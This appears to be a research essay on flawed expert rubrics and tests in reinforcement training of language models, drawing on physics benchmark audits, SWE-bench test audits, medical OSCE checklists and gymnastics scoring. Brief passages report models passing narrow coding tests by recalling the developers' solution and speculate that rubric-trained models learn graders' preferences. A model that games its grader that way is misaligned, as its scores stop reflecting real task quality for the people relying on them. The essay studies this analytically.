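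The study also suggests that reviewers easily miss such errors. Two of the three analysts pointed out all three factual errors, and both had used an AI assistant to check figures on most or all of the questions. The analyst who worked without the assistant mentioned none of the errors and preferred the faulty expert rubric for Shake Shack. Three people are too few to show that the assistant caused this difference, and correctness was only one of several qualities the guidelines asked them to consider. Still, checking a rubric's facts seems to take separate work, such as looking up company filings, that an expert can easily skip when reading for overall quality.

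### Auditing a strong model's failures

If wrong criteria make up much of what a strong model still fails, specialists who examine its failures should find them. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe how physicists did this with answer keys, reexamining six benchmarks whose questions have definite final answers. On four of them, they gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol one to five attempts per question and reviewed only the 250 questions, out of 502, on which the original grader had rejected every attempt.

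The reviewers sorted these apparent failures into three groups. In a model error, the question and answer key were sound, but the model's answer was wrong. In a grader error, the grader rejected a correct answer, often because its formula was written in a different but equivalent form. In a benchmark error, the question or answer key was defective.

| Benchmark | Rejected questions | Benchmark error | Grader error | Model error |
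|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 250 | 143 (57%) | 95 (38%) | 12 (5%) |

HLE-Physics resembles expert rubrics most closely, because specialists wrote its questions and answers. It is the physics part of *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of graduate-level questions. The correct answer to one question is a ratio of two quantities that can't be negative. The model answered 2 − √2, or about 0.59, but the answer key listed −√2. The question's author derived the right expression but made an arithmetic mistake in the last step.

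Defects account for 88% of the model's apparent failures on HLE-Physics. The reviewers did not check the 104 questions that the grader had marked correct, so the defect rate for the whole set is at least 43%. For two other expert-written benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed questions regardless of how the model had done. They found defects in 30 of 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, and in 21 of 56 in CritPt, a set of research-level problems. They found 2 model errors in CMT-Benchmark and 5 in CritPt.

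Many of these defects were missing assumptions rather than false answers. A CritPt question about a magnetic system did not specify which of two common conventions to use, and the resulting energies differ by a factor of four. The experts repaired such questions where they could. On CMT-Benchmark, they repaired 29 questions and excluded one. The model's average accuracy then rose from 61% to 87% under the same grading procedure.

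Some features of the review may have favored the model. If a question was defective, reviewers recorded a benchmark error even if the model's answer was also wrong. On the four benchmarks in the table, reviewers saw the model's answer and a preliminary review written by an AI system before reaching their verdicts, which could have swayed them. Reviewers disagreed on 56 (29%) of the 196 questions that two people reviewed, and a third review settled each disagreement.

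Most of these disputes were about whether the benchmark or the grader was at fault, and only 22 involved a possible model error. If the model had been at fault in all 22, it would have accounted for at most 34 of the 250 failures, or 14%. So the main finding doesn't depend on how the third reviews turned out, although 54 questions had only one reviewer.

The physics percentages for answer keys don't carry over to rubrics. A wrong answer key reverses the reward for the whole response, whereas a wrong criterion affects only its own points and other criteria can outweigh it. A specialist can also derive the answer to a physics question independently. It is harder to show that a criterion about legal strategy or a patient's care is wrong, and some disputed criteria will be matters of judgment.

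The study does support the more general conclusions that specialists make mistakes even when writing a single answer to a question they chose, and that such mistakes can account for most of a strong model's apparent errors. Both should apply to rubrics to some degree. Ansari and colleagues also warn that training on flawed benchmarks could reinforce incorrect behavior and penalize correct reasoning. This is plausible given how GRPO works, but they did not test it.

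Auditing failures takes less work as models improve. In the opening example, a specialist who checks only the criteria that the 98% policy fails reads about 7 out of 100 and finds all 5 wrong ones. With the 60% policy, the specialist would have to read 43 to find the same 5. The clinical comparison by Ismail and colleagues seems a good candidate for such an audit because three models failed the same 55 critical criteria. The team had also kept only scenarios on which the models scored poorly, which favors wrong criteria as well as hard ones.

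Auditing the criteria that the model fails still takes considerable expert time. The physicists wrote 446 reviews for 250 questions, not counting the third reviews that settled disagreements. The audit also misses every mistake that the model shares with the rubric's author, because the model meets those criteria. It can therefore only correct the rubric in the model's favor. Checking a random sample of the criteria that the model meets would reveal some of these mistakes but take more expert time. If the model is better at the subject than the reviewer, the reviewer may also be unable to tell whether the failed criterion or the model is wrong.

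Comparing models of different strength could help reviewers decide which criteria to check first. Stronger models should meet a valid criterion more often than weaker ones, so a criterion they meet less often deserves a check. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, applied this idea to benchmark questions with a method called BSDProbe. They ranked six models from weakest to strongest by their performance on each benchmark, collected 20 responses per model and question, and flagged questions on which accuracy fell significantly somewhere along the ranking.

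The method flagged 48–58% of the questions in GPQA, a science benchmark, and 4–28% of those in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, depending on which six models the team used. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of models, and Hu and colleagues stress that a flag is only a reason to look more closely. The method also needs 120 responses per question, so applying it to all of PRBench's criteria would take about 2.3 million grader verdicts before specialists read any of the flagged criteria.

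### Dropping disputed criteria

A trainer who can't settle whether a criterion is right could delete it, which takes little effort and replaces that criterion's possibly harmful signal with none. PRBench's independent experts disputed about 1,180 criteria, and deleting them all would leave an average of more than 16 per rubric.

Disputed criteria may well be among the most useful, because experts are more likely to disagree about difficult points, where a strong policy still has something to learn. If a trainer deleted every criterion that the 98% policy in the opening example consistently fails, the 5 wrong criteria would disappear, but so would any valid ones the policy had yet to learn. Every response would then pass all the remaining criteria, causing advantage collapse. In the study by Ismail and colleagues, a trainer who took the models' shared failure as proof that a criterion was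 bad would delete the one that could teach them what the falling blood marker meant.

Models can do some of the sorting. *APTER* (2026) instructs a model to audit automatically written criteria and mark each one keep, modify or delete. The auditor looks for defects such as criteria that overlap or combine several points. It costs much less than specialists, and it can detect an overlap without knowing much about the subject. It does need that knowledge to judge whether a criterion is true, and an auditor that makes the same mistake as the policy could delete the criterion that would have corrected it.

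Repairing a criterion preserves more of the signal than deleting it. In their physics audit, Ansari and colleagues removed all 86 defective questions from HLE-Physics, which left 116 of 202. On CMT-Benchmark they repaired 29 of the 30 defective questions, which left 49 of 50. The repairs required specialists in each subfield, who outlined their own approach to a problem before checking its reference solution. For a rubric, a specialist would similarly answer the prompt before reading the disputed criterion. That takes much longer than marking "agree" or "disagree", and it helps only if the specialist can still answer the prompt better than the rubric's author did.

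## Correct answers that the rubric's authors did not foresee

A criterion can be factually correct and still be unfair. A specialist who writes with one good answer in mind may require the drug, citation or intermediate step from that answer, even when others work as well or better. A good response can meet this narrow criterion without saying anything false, but it would have to say something false to meet a wrong one. The unfairness only appears when a response reaches the same goal in a different way.

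The tick rubric awards 5 points for naming doxycycline as the treatment. Doxycycline treats early Lyme disease, but amoxicillin and cefuroxime work about as well. Response C matched the specialist's ideal answer and scored 1.00. Suppose the policy produces Response E, which gives the same advice except that it presents all three drugs as good options and explains which of them suits a patient who is pregnant, allergic to penicillin or about to spend a week in the sun. Response E is more useful to the patient than Response C. But a grader that takes the criterion literally will withhold the 5 points because Response E doesn't name doxycycline as *the* treatment, so it scores 20/25 = 0.80.

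A more lenient grader would mark the criterion as met, and Response E would tie with Response C. So the rubric either penalizes the improvement or ignores it. If seven of eight responses resemble C and one resembles E, literal grading gives E an advantage of −2.65, and GRPO trains the model to produce the best answer in the group less often.

The same criterion becomes less fair as the policy improves, much as experienced clinicians can lose points on examination checklists. Suppose a weak policy recommends no suitable drug in 50% of its responses and a good alternative to doxycycline in 2%. Both kinds of response fail the criterion, so about 4% of the failures are unfair. If a strong policy recommends no suitable drug in 1% of its responses and a good alternative in 10%, about 91% of its failures are unfair, and failing the criterion mostly indicates a different choice of drug rather than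 ignorance.

### How often rubrics are too rigid

In *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026), three experts critiqued 85 rubrics and sorted the recurring faults into eight types. One type, "misaligned or rigid", covers rubrics that grade the wrong objective or build in a false assumption. It also covers rubrics that predictably penalize good answers because they set needlessly strict requirements that the prompt neither states nor implies. Typical signs are insisting on one tool or method where several would do, assuming a particular jurisdiction, and deducting points for reasonable caveats.

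The experts gave this label to 63.2% of the human-curated rubrics and 20.0% of the model-written ones. But they found vague language in only 52.6% of the human-curated rubrics, compared with 86.7% of the model-written ones. This may be because specific criteria are harder to misread but more likely to exclude alternatives. For example, naming doxycycline lets a weak grader check the treatment but also makes the criterion narrow.

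The 63.2% is imprecise. The published percentages match 12 of 19 human-curated rubrics and 6 of 30 model-written ones, and the 95% confidence interval for 12 of 19 is roughly 41% to 81%. The human-curated rubrics came from AdvancedIF and a benchmark for research agents, so they are weak evidence about medicine or law. The label also applies to a whole rubric, so it doesn't show how many criteria are at fault or whether they are narrow or simply off target.

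Even experts found the category hard to apply. Pairs of annotators agreed on it 80% of the time, the lowest rate of the eight types, with a kappa of 0.57. Qi and colleagues attribute this to different thresholds for what counts as too strict. When they tested GPT-5.2 as a detector, it reached an F1 score of 0.75. F1 combines the share of the detector's flags that are right with the share of real cases it finds, and 1 is perfect. Three statistical signals, such as disagreement between graders, scored 0.55 to 0.56, barely above the 0.54 or so from flagging every rubric. Graders can apply a narrow criterion consistently, so their disagreements don't reveal it.

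A later version of the study treats rigid rubrics as a separate category. A model rewrote half of the criteria in 60 sound rubrics so that each required one exact phrasing, format or method. GPT-5.5's scores for the rubrics' content validity fell by 2.04 standard deviations, but its scores for the relevance of individual criteria fell by only 0.38. A reviewer who mainly checks whether a criterion is relevant could therefore easily miss that it is too narrow.

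PRBench's quality check may miss criteria that reject good answers. Akyürek and colleagues had an independent expert mark "agree" or "disagree" for each criterion in the finished rubric. A specialist who reads "Names doxycycline as the treatment" will probably agree, because doxycycline is a good treatment. The high agreement rate is therefore only weak evidence that the criteria accept other good answers.

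### Coding tests that reject working solutions

Narrow criteria are easiest to measure in programming, because engineers can run an unexpected solution and see whether it works. In SWE-bench and its successors, a model reads a description of a real software problem and changes the code. Hidden tests from the developers' own fix then grade the result. As OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out, developers write such tests to validate one specific change, so the tests may reject other ways of solving the problem. Criteria that a specialist derives from an ideal answer may likewise reject other correct answers.

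OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a 500-problem benchmark. Three engineers had already screened each problem in 2024, partly to remove unfair tests. For the audit, at least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests enforced particular implementation details and rejected working solutions. In another 18.8%, the tests required functions that the description didn't mention.

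One problem required a tool to read type hints in Python code. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which appeared in the developers' fix but not in the task description. A solution that read the hints correctly but used another name failed. The 35.5% amounts to 49 problems, so narrow tests affected at least 9.8% of the benchmark despite the earlier screening.

A model can pass narrow tests if it knows the author's solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. A model trained on a rubric could similarly learn to satisfy it without remembering the answers, because the reward teaches the model which choices the rubric's authors prefer.

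OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken. In October, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reported repairing or removing 480 of the 731 tasks, although about half of these had defects in the grading setup or environment. The defect most like a narrow rubric criterion is a test that requires behavior, names or files missing from the instructions, and it was the main defect in 141 tasks, or 19% of the benchmark.

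Dan and colleagues audited the tasks for defects in two ways. In the first audit, a model compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution without running anything, and a human auditor reviewed the results. This audit flagged 161 tasks. In the second, four setups built on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 attempted every task, and another model examined each failure. It flagged a task if the tests had rejected a solution that followed a reasonable reading of the instructions. The second audit flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the first audit had not flagged.

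One task asked for a scan of installed Mac applications. If an application's name was unreadable, the program had to use the name of its folder. Two setups followed this instruction and reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample" because the developers' code removed the ".app" ending. The mismatch became obvious once a capable agent followed the instructions and failed.

The 39 tasks were flagged but not confirmed as defective, and engineers left 43 of all 200 flagged tasks unchanged. Still, the result suggests that rereading a rubric won't reveal all its narrow criteria. Strong models can help find the rest by producing good answers that the rubric's author did not foresee.

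The engineers' usual repair doesn't work for rubrics. They kept the tests and added the missing requirement to the instructions, stating the required behavior but not how to implement it. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then had to pass the tests using only the new instructions. After the "Sample.app" repair, all five systems shown solved a task that none had solved before. But a trainer can't sensibly add "and recommend doxycycline" to a patient's question, so they have to change the criterion instead.

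As with the physics answer keys, the rates don't carry over to rubrics either, because a single failed test fails the whole task.

### Wording criteria more broadly

One remedy is to describe the goal in each criterion instead of the step. *RefGrader* (2025), which grades competition proofs, has a model assign points to milestones that don't depend on a particular solution. In algebra, a milestone might be an essential bound, however the solver derived it. The doxycycline criterion would become "names an antibiotic that cures early Lyme disease".

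This wording allows amoxicillin, but the grader now has to determine which antibiotics work without the rubric's help, and a weak grader may mark the same answer differently each time. In the terms of Qi and colleagues, the rubric has gone from rigid to "ungrounded", meaning that it requires a factual check without providing the information needed to make it.

Listing the accepted alternatives avoids this problem. For legal examinations, *SoK* (2026) proposes separate grading paths for alternative answers. It also proposes judging later steps against the candidate's own earlier decision, so that the candidate doesn't repeatedly lose points for one unexpected choice. Lists are easy to apply consistently, but they cover only the alternatives their author foresaw. They can also be easier to game, because a response that mentions every plausible drug is sure to include an accepted one.

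Negative criteria offer a third option. Chen and colleagues argue that when a question has many correct answers, its typical errors are often easier to list than the correct answers. The tick specialist could leave the choice of antibiotic open and deduct points for one that doesn't work, such as cephalexin. The table compares the four wordings on three responses, the second of which lists doxycycline, amoxicillin, cefuroxime and cephalexin as equally good.

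| Criterion | Recommends only amoxicillin | Lists all four drugs | Names no drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names doxycycline as the treatment (+5) | 0 | 0 or +5 | 0 |
| Names an antibiotic that cures early Lyme disease (+5) | +5, if the grader knows this | +5 | 0 |
| Names doxycycline, amoxicillin or cefuroxime (+5) | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| Recommends an antibiotic that doesn't work, such as cephalexin (−5) | 0 | −5 | 0 |

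The negative criterion penalizes the padded list but scores good advice the same as no advice. Combining it with the list of accepted drugs works better here, because only the amoxicillin response earns a net 5 points. But a good treatment missing from the list still earns no points. And once the policy stops recommending useless drugs, the negative criterion no longer affects training.

### Letting the grader credit equivalents

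A trainer can also keep the narrow criterion and let the grader decide when another answer deserves the same credit. *QED-Nano* (2026), which trains a small model to prove theorems, does this in its grading prompt. If a proof uses a different valid method, the grader awards points for the steps that play the same logical role as the rubric's checkpoints.

Discretion to credit unforeseen answers can make even human grading less consistent. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, told five experts to treat the marking scheme as a reference rather than a rigid checklist, so that novel proofs would get credit. For the 41% of proofs graded by more than one expert, marks on the 0–7 scale were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. One point is about 0.14 on a 0–1 scale, enough to reverse the order of two strong responses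 in GRPO. The study doesn't isolate how much of the disagreement came from discretion.

Removing the scheme entirely reduces grading accuracy much more. o3 came within one point of the experts' mark on 76.5% of proofs when it had the marking scheme and a reference solution, but on only 49.5% when it had neither. Without them, its marks were also 0.92 points too high on average. So a grader should probably have the rubric even if it is allowed to depart from it.

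Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, trained a grader that compares two responses using a rubric. The grader first judges whether the rubric is helpful or misleading, and ignores it if it seems misleading. In a preliminary test with Qwen3-8B, poor rubrics had lowered the share of correct judgments from 61.0% to 49.3%. On the benchmark RM-Bench, the trained grader scored 87.8%, against 81.3% for a similar grader without rubrics. With a second base model, Tulu3-8B, the trained grader's advantage was much smaller (65.6% against 64.9%).

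The rubrics were model-written, and a rubric can mislead without being narrow. The training also relied on labels showing which response was better, which are hardest to obtain where the policy knows more than the available experts.

Grader discretion suits proofs because a capable grader can check an unfamiliar argument step by step. But the grader can't establish from the text of a medical answer alone that two drugs work equally well. If it accepts plausible claims of equivalence, the policy could learn to defend a worse treatment persuasively. A strict criterion prevents this but also rejects some better treatments.

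### Testing criteria against other good answers

*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) proposes a test for needlessly narrow criteria. The method takes a response that fails a criterion, edits it to meet the criterion, and has a model compare the two versions. If the edit doesn't improve the response, the method rejects the criterion.

Its example is a multiple-choice question about prime numbers, with a criterion that requires at least two separate reasoning steps. Removing those steps from one response makes it worse, but this doesn't establish that two steps are needed, because the edit also removes the whole justification. A second response already justifies the answer in one step, and splitting that step in two doesn't improve it, which shows that the justification matters rather than the number of steps.

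For the tick rubric, a trainer could edit Response E so that it recommends only doxycycline. If the edited version is no better, the criterion needs rewriting. The test works only if someone supplies a good alternative and the comparing model can recognize its quality. A strong policy makes good alternatives easier to find, but it also makes their quality harder for the comparing model to recognize.

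Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, use a signal that is easier to obtain in a system that generates rubrics. They compare how often five responses from a stronger model and three from a weaker one meet each criterion, and delete the criterion if the stronger model's rate is more than 10 percentage points lower. Suppose a criterion requires doxycycline. If all three weak responses name it and one of the five strong ones recommends amoxicillin instead, the rates are 100% and 80%, so the criterion is deleted. It would also be deleted if that strong response had carelessly omitted the drug. And if the weak responses often fail to name any drug, the narrow criterion is kept.

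Tkachenko and colleagues report that their rubrics' rankings of responses match those of expert-written rubrics 9% more closely than the best competing method's rankings do. This result can't show that their rubrics are fairer to answers the experts did not foresee, because a rubric that corrected the experts' narrow criteria would match the experts' rankings less closely.

### The missing measurement

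None of these studies shows how often expert rubrics used in training penalize superior answers. *RIFT* counts faulty rubrics but doesn't check which answers they penalize, and the coding audits examine tests rather than rubrics.

To measure this problem directly, researchers would have other specialists compare each answer from a strong model with the rubric author's ideal answer, without seeing the rubric or knowing who wrote which answer. The researchers would then count how often the rubric gives the preferred answer a lower score, and check whether a narrow, wrong or missing criterion is responsible. To learn whether such errors matter for training, they would also have to train one policy on the original criteria and another on corrected ones.

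Even this count would probably underestimate the problem, because the specialists may share the author's habits and prefer the familiar approach. A better but unfamiliar answer would then never be counted.

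## How human examiners grade performance at the top of the scale

Medical schools have long graded people with checklists that resemble expert rubrics, and researchers have tested whether more experienced doctors score higher on them. Most of these checklists come from the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which candidates move through a series of short stations. At each one, an examiner watches and marks them as they perform a task, such as questioning an actor who plays a patient.

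### Checklists and global ratings

An OSCE checklist names specific actions, and the examiner usually marks each as done or not done. A global rating is the examiner's overall judgment of the performance, for example on a five-point scale from "fail" to "excellent pass".

Checklist and domain-based ratings usually agree. Mahmoud (2023), in *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings*, compared them for 71 final-year students in Riyadh, who each completed three ten-minute stations. Checklist scores correlated at 0.86 with broader ratings of competence, communication, knowledge and empathy. However, the same doctor filled in both forms for each student, so one judgment could have influenced the other.

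Global ratings can also be at least as reliable as checklists. Cunnington, Neville and Norman had examiners grade 39 students with detailed checklists and 57 others with a single global rating per station, and the two methods were equally reliable. Regehr, MacRae and colleagues (1998) found in *Comparing the Psychometric Properties of Checklists and Global Rating Scales* that experts' global ratings were more consistent across stations than checklists and measured skill better. Having the experts fill in a checklist as well didn't improve their ratings.

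### When experienced clinicians score lower

*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) reports the best-known case of disagreement between checklist and global scores. The study compared 14 clinical clerks (medical students on placement), 14 family practice residents (doctors in training) and 14 practicing family physicians. Each participant interviewed two actors playing psychiatric patients. The physicians scored significantly higher than both other groups on a global score, which combined five 5-point scales, but significantly lower than both on the checklist.

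Two psychiatric interviews are a narrow basis for a general claim about checklists. Wood and Pugh (2019), in *Are rating scales really better than checklists*, also point out that the stations were set at the clerks' level. In an earlier study with eight psychiatry stations, residents received higher global ratings than clerks but similar checklist scores, so the checklist scores did not reflect the difference between the groups, but they did not reverse it either.

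One remedy would be to add what the experts do differently to the checklist, but Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002) concluded that the patterns of expertise were too subtle to count. To look for them, the researchers classified every utterance in videotaped interviews with groups of the same size, as reported in *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*. Questions made up 76% of the clerks' utterances and 67% of the physicians'. The physicians spent more of their time summarizing, informing and expressing empathy, which a checklist that counts questions doesn't credit, but only the use of summaries differed significantly between the groups.

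A similar drop appeared in a manual skill. In *Comparison of a dichotomous versus trichotomous checklist for neonatal intubation* (2022), Johnston, Sawyer and colleagues had 23 students, doctors and other staff insert a breathing tube into a mannequin of a newborn. Four specialists from other hospitals, who did not know how experienced each person was, scored videos of the attempts using one checklist with yes/no items and another that allowed partial credit.

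| Successful intubations of real patients | Yes/no checklist (maximum 18) | Partial-credit checklist (maximum 36) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 16.1 |
| 1–29 | 10.0 | 22.2 |
| 30–100 | 13.8 | 27.9 |
| More than 100 | 10.5 | 22.4 |

On both checklists, the most experienced group scored about as low as people with fewer than 30 intubations. Johnston and colleagues write that this group did well on global ratings, but don't report those ratings by experience. Across all 23 people, the yes/no checklist and the global ratings correlated at 0.85, so the two methods agreed over most of the range. The drop is based on only a few people per group, and the significance test compared all four groups together, so it doesn't establish a difference between the two most experienced groups.

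The usual explanation is that experts skip steps that novices need. Johnston and colleagues suggest that experienced staff assess the situation quickly and leave out parts of the preparation. Experts also need fewer questions to reach a diagnosis, according to Chumley's *What Does an OSCE Checklist Measure?* (2008), and they lose a point for each question they leave out.

Chumley also describes two students who examine a patient with a headache. One asks about nausea and vision changes because the patient's earlier answers suggested migraine, while the other asks every patient these questions. Both earn the same points, although an experienced doctor watching them would notice that the first is reasoning and the second is following a routine. Chumley considers checklists ideal for tasks with one best method, such as starting an intravenous line. When good doctors approach a task in different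 ways, a checklist has the same weakness as a rubric with narrow criteria.

The lower scores could be partly deserved, however, because skipped steps are sometimes necessary. Staff who omit preparation may be unprepared if an intubation turns out to be difficult. Johnston and colleagues note that experts in aviation and surgery recommend following checklists strictly, and also suggest that senior doctors may be out of practice. To find out whether the scores are deserved, researchers would have to check whether the omitted steps affect real patients, but both studies used simulations.

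This explanation probably applies less to language models. A doctor saves time by skipping a step, but a model can add a routine remark in almost no time. A model trained on a checklist that rewards thoroughness would therefore be more likely to give exhaustive answers than to score low. Students adapt in a similar way. Mahmoud describes an experiment by McIlroy and colleagues in which students who expected to be graded with a checklist asked many closed questions. They did better on the checklist and worse on the overall rating than students who expected to be rated overall.

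### Checklists that track expertise

Other checklists do give experts the highest scores. *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* (Nielsen, Gotzsche and Eika, 2013) tested one for ultrasound scans of the heart. Fifteen interns, 15 cardiology residents and 15 consultants scanned the same healthy man. An expert then graded the saved images without knowing who had made them. The median score was 110 out of 440 for interns, 264 for residents and 307 for consultants.

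This checklist scored the images rather than the steps that produced them. The expert graded features such as anatomical presentation and technical settings from 1 to 5, and gave 0 if an image was missing. A consultant who took a shortcut lost points only if it made the images worse. The consultants were the fastest, with a median of 17 minutes, compared with 22 for residents and 35 for interns.

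Nielsen and colleagues suggest that their checklist separated the groups because it used five grades instead of yes or no. But partial credit didn't prevent the drop in the intubation study, so grading the result may have mattered more. The evidence for their checklist is also limited, because the expert who graded the scans had helped design it and everyone scanned the same easy subject. In a pilot test with nine other physicians and three subjects, two of whom had heart disease, consultants didn't score significantly higher than residents, although there were only three people in each group.

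Wood and Pugh used a broader set of tasks to test the claim that checklists miss expertise. They analyzed 27 stations from three annual examinations, each taken by 73 to 86 internal medicine residents in their first to fourth year of training. At 13 stations, scores rose with training equally on checklists and rating scales. Only one station had a rise that appeared on the rating scale but not on the checklist.

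The researchers suggest several possible reasons for the difference from the 1999 result. For example, their checklists focused on the key features of each case instead of everything a doctor might do, and their stations were hard enough for fourth-year residents. But the same examiner completed both forms, which could have made the scores more alike. The study also included no practicing physicians, so it can't show whether scores would have kept rising after training.

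Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, tested shorter lists more directly. Four clinicians reviewed the checklists for six cases, each about 20 items long, and picked the items that help distinguish between competing diagnoses. The researchers then compared 155 fourth-year students' scores on the full and shortened lists. Average item discrimination, which measures how well an item separates stronger from weaker candidates, was 0.28 on the full lists and 0.42 on the short ones. The short lists were also more reliable, although their items were no harder. All the candidates were students, so the study doesn't show that a short list would rank experts correctly.

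| Study | Most experienced group | What the checklist scored | Result at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodges and colleagues (1999) | Family physicians | Interview content, at clerk level | Below residents and clerks |
| Johnston and colleagues | Staff with more than 100 intubations | Steps of a procedure | Below staff with 30–100 intubations |
| Nielsen and colleagues | Consultants | Quality of the images | Above residents |
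| Wood and Pugh | Fourth-year residents | Key features of hard cases | Rose with training at 13 of 27 stations |

These studies differ in too many ways to identify a single cause, but they suggest that a checklist is more likely to track expertise if it scores results or important decisions and the task is hard enough to challenge the best candidates. In the tick rubric, recognizing early Lyme disease is an important decision. A criterion that required asking about fever, headache and fatigue would mostly measure thoroughness.

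### Ceiling effects and unused top marks

Even a checklist that ranks people correctly can have a ceiling effect. This happens when a test is so easy for a group that many members score at or near the maximum, which hides the differences between them. A saturated criterion in a rubric is the same problem at the level of a single item.

Mahmoud's checklist scores bunched somewhat toward the top, more than the broader ratings did. The average checklist score was 80.5%, and at least one student scored 100%. The broader ratings also reached 100%, so switching to overall judgments doesn't by itself remove a ceiling.

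The reversal in the intubation study differs from a ceiling effect because the most experienced group, at 10.5 out of 18, had plenty of room to score higher. If such scores served as rewards, GRPO would have nothing to reinforce at a ceiling, but under a reversal it would reinforce the less skilled performance.

Most medical examinations exist to decide who passes, so examiners can tolerate a ceiling at which excellent students tie. *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE* (Homer, Fuller and Hallam, 2020) compared two ways of weighting checklist items in a graduation examination. The choice changed the outcome for only 3% of candidates, but for about 30% of those near the pass mark, where accuracy matters most. Once the policy is strong, rubric training needs accuracy at the top of the scale, because the update then depends on small differences between good answers.

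Examiners can also compress the top of a scale by avoiding its highest marks. British universities typically mark essays out of 100 and treat 70 as first-class work, but examiners in the humanities seldom go much above 80, so an outstanding essay may score only a few marks more than a very good one. Some examiners may save the highest marks for better work, and others may not want to defend them to a second marker.

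Vague descriptions make the highest marks harder to award. In the global rating scale that Nielsen and colleagues used, the lower grades depend on what a doctor could do with the images. For example, a "poor" scan allows only a qualitative assessment, while a "good" one also allows measurements. The top grade, "very good", requires "exceptionally good" images, which gives the examiner no comparable test. Residents and consultants both had a median of 4 out of 5, so at most 7 of the 15 consultants received a 5.

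As with rubrics, it is hard to specify the best work in advance. But an examiner might still see that one performance is better than another, which is the judgment used in pairwise grading.

### How gymnastics replaced the perfect 10

Gymnastics used to cap scores at 10 but has since removed the limit. Nadia Comăneci received the first 10 at an Olympic Games in 1976, and in 1988 Daniela Silivaș received seven 10s at a single Games. Judging later became stricter, and no gymnast has received a 10 at the Olympics since 1992.

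Stricter judging lowered gymnastics scores but kept the cap on credit for difficulty. Judges gave each routine a start value of up to 10, based on its content, and deducted points for errors. Once a routine qualified for a start value of 10, a harder skill added no points and increased the risk of a deduction.

The best gymnasts' scores were also so close that a small judging error could decide a medal. In the men's all-around final at the 2004 Olympics, judges gave a routine by Yang Tae-young of South Korea a start value of 9.9 instead of 10. He finished third, 0.049 points behind the winner, Paul Hamm of the United States. With the missing 0.1 points, Yang would have finished first if nothing else had changed.

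In 2006, the International Gymnastics Federation introduced a score that is the sum of a difficulty score and an execution score. The difficulty score is the total value of the hardest skills in the routine, plus credit for certain combinations and required elements. It has no upper limit. The execution score starts at 10 and falls with each error.

Suppose Gymnast A performs a clean routine and Gymnast B performs a harder one with more errors. Both routines would have qualified for the full start value under the old rules, and each routine's deductions don't change under the new ones.

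| | Gymnast A | Gymnast B |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty score | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| Deductions for errors | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Old score | 10 − 1.0 = 9.0 | 10 − 1.4 = 8.6 |
| New score | 5.8 + 9.0 = 14.8 | 6.6 + 8.6 = 15.2 |

The new system reverses the ranking because it counts the extra difficulty. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much difficulty should matter compared with clean execution. Critics complained that the change encouraged risky skills over artistry.

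After gymnastics removed the limit on scores, officials still had to decide the value of any new skill that wasn't in the rules. In 2019, Simone Biles introduced a dismount from the balance beam with two somersaults and two twists. The international federation valued it at 0.8 points, which Biles and the US federation considered too low. The international federation defended the value partly on safety grounds, saying a higher one might have tempted less capable gymnasts to try the dismount. With a rubric that has no maximum score, someone would likewise have to decide how many points an unforeseen answer deserves.

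## What comparisons between physicians and models show

In three studies published between May 2025 and June 2026, OpenAI scored physicians and language models on the same scale. In two of them, a grader applied physician-written rubrics, and in the third, physicians rated the responses directly. A model scored higher than the physicians in all three. If models now know more medicine than the people who write their rubrics, the problems described so far are no longer hypothetical. But the studies measured written answers, which depend on much besides knowledge.

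### HealthBench and the physicians' edits

HealthBench, the benchmark behind some of the first rubric training experiments, has 48,562 criteria. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who between them had practiced in 60 countries. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the benchmark's conversations were generated synthetically and by people testing models for weaknesses, and OpenAI selected them for difficulty.

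OpenAI also had physicians answer the prompts, either on their own or by editing a model's responses. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians who edited responses from September 2024 models raised the responses' scores, and that physicians who wrote without a model's help scored lowest. Editing no longer raised scores when the responses came from the April 2025 models, o3 and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 graded the responses, and its grades matched physicians' grades about as often as physicians' grades matched each other.

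Physicians' edits stopped raising scores even though the scores were still far from the maximum (o3 scored 0.60 on the whole benchmark). The physicians either didn't see what was missing or made changes that earned no points under the rubrics.

Suppose a physician edits a reply to the tick question that meets the first four criteria and scores 23/25 = 0.92. She finds it too long, so she cuts the warning signs down to one, and she adds a sensible suggestion to photograph the rash every day. The rubric gives no points for the suggestion, and the cut loses 4 points, so the score falls to 19/25 = 0.76. To raise the score, she would have had to guess that the rubric's author wanted a remark about pregnancy and allergies. But she could easily improve a reply that didn't mention Lyme disease. So editing can stop raising scores as models improve, even if the editors still know more than the models.

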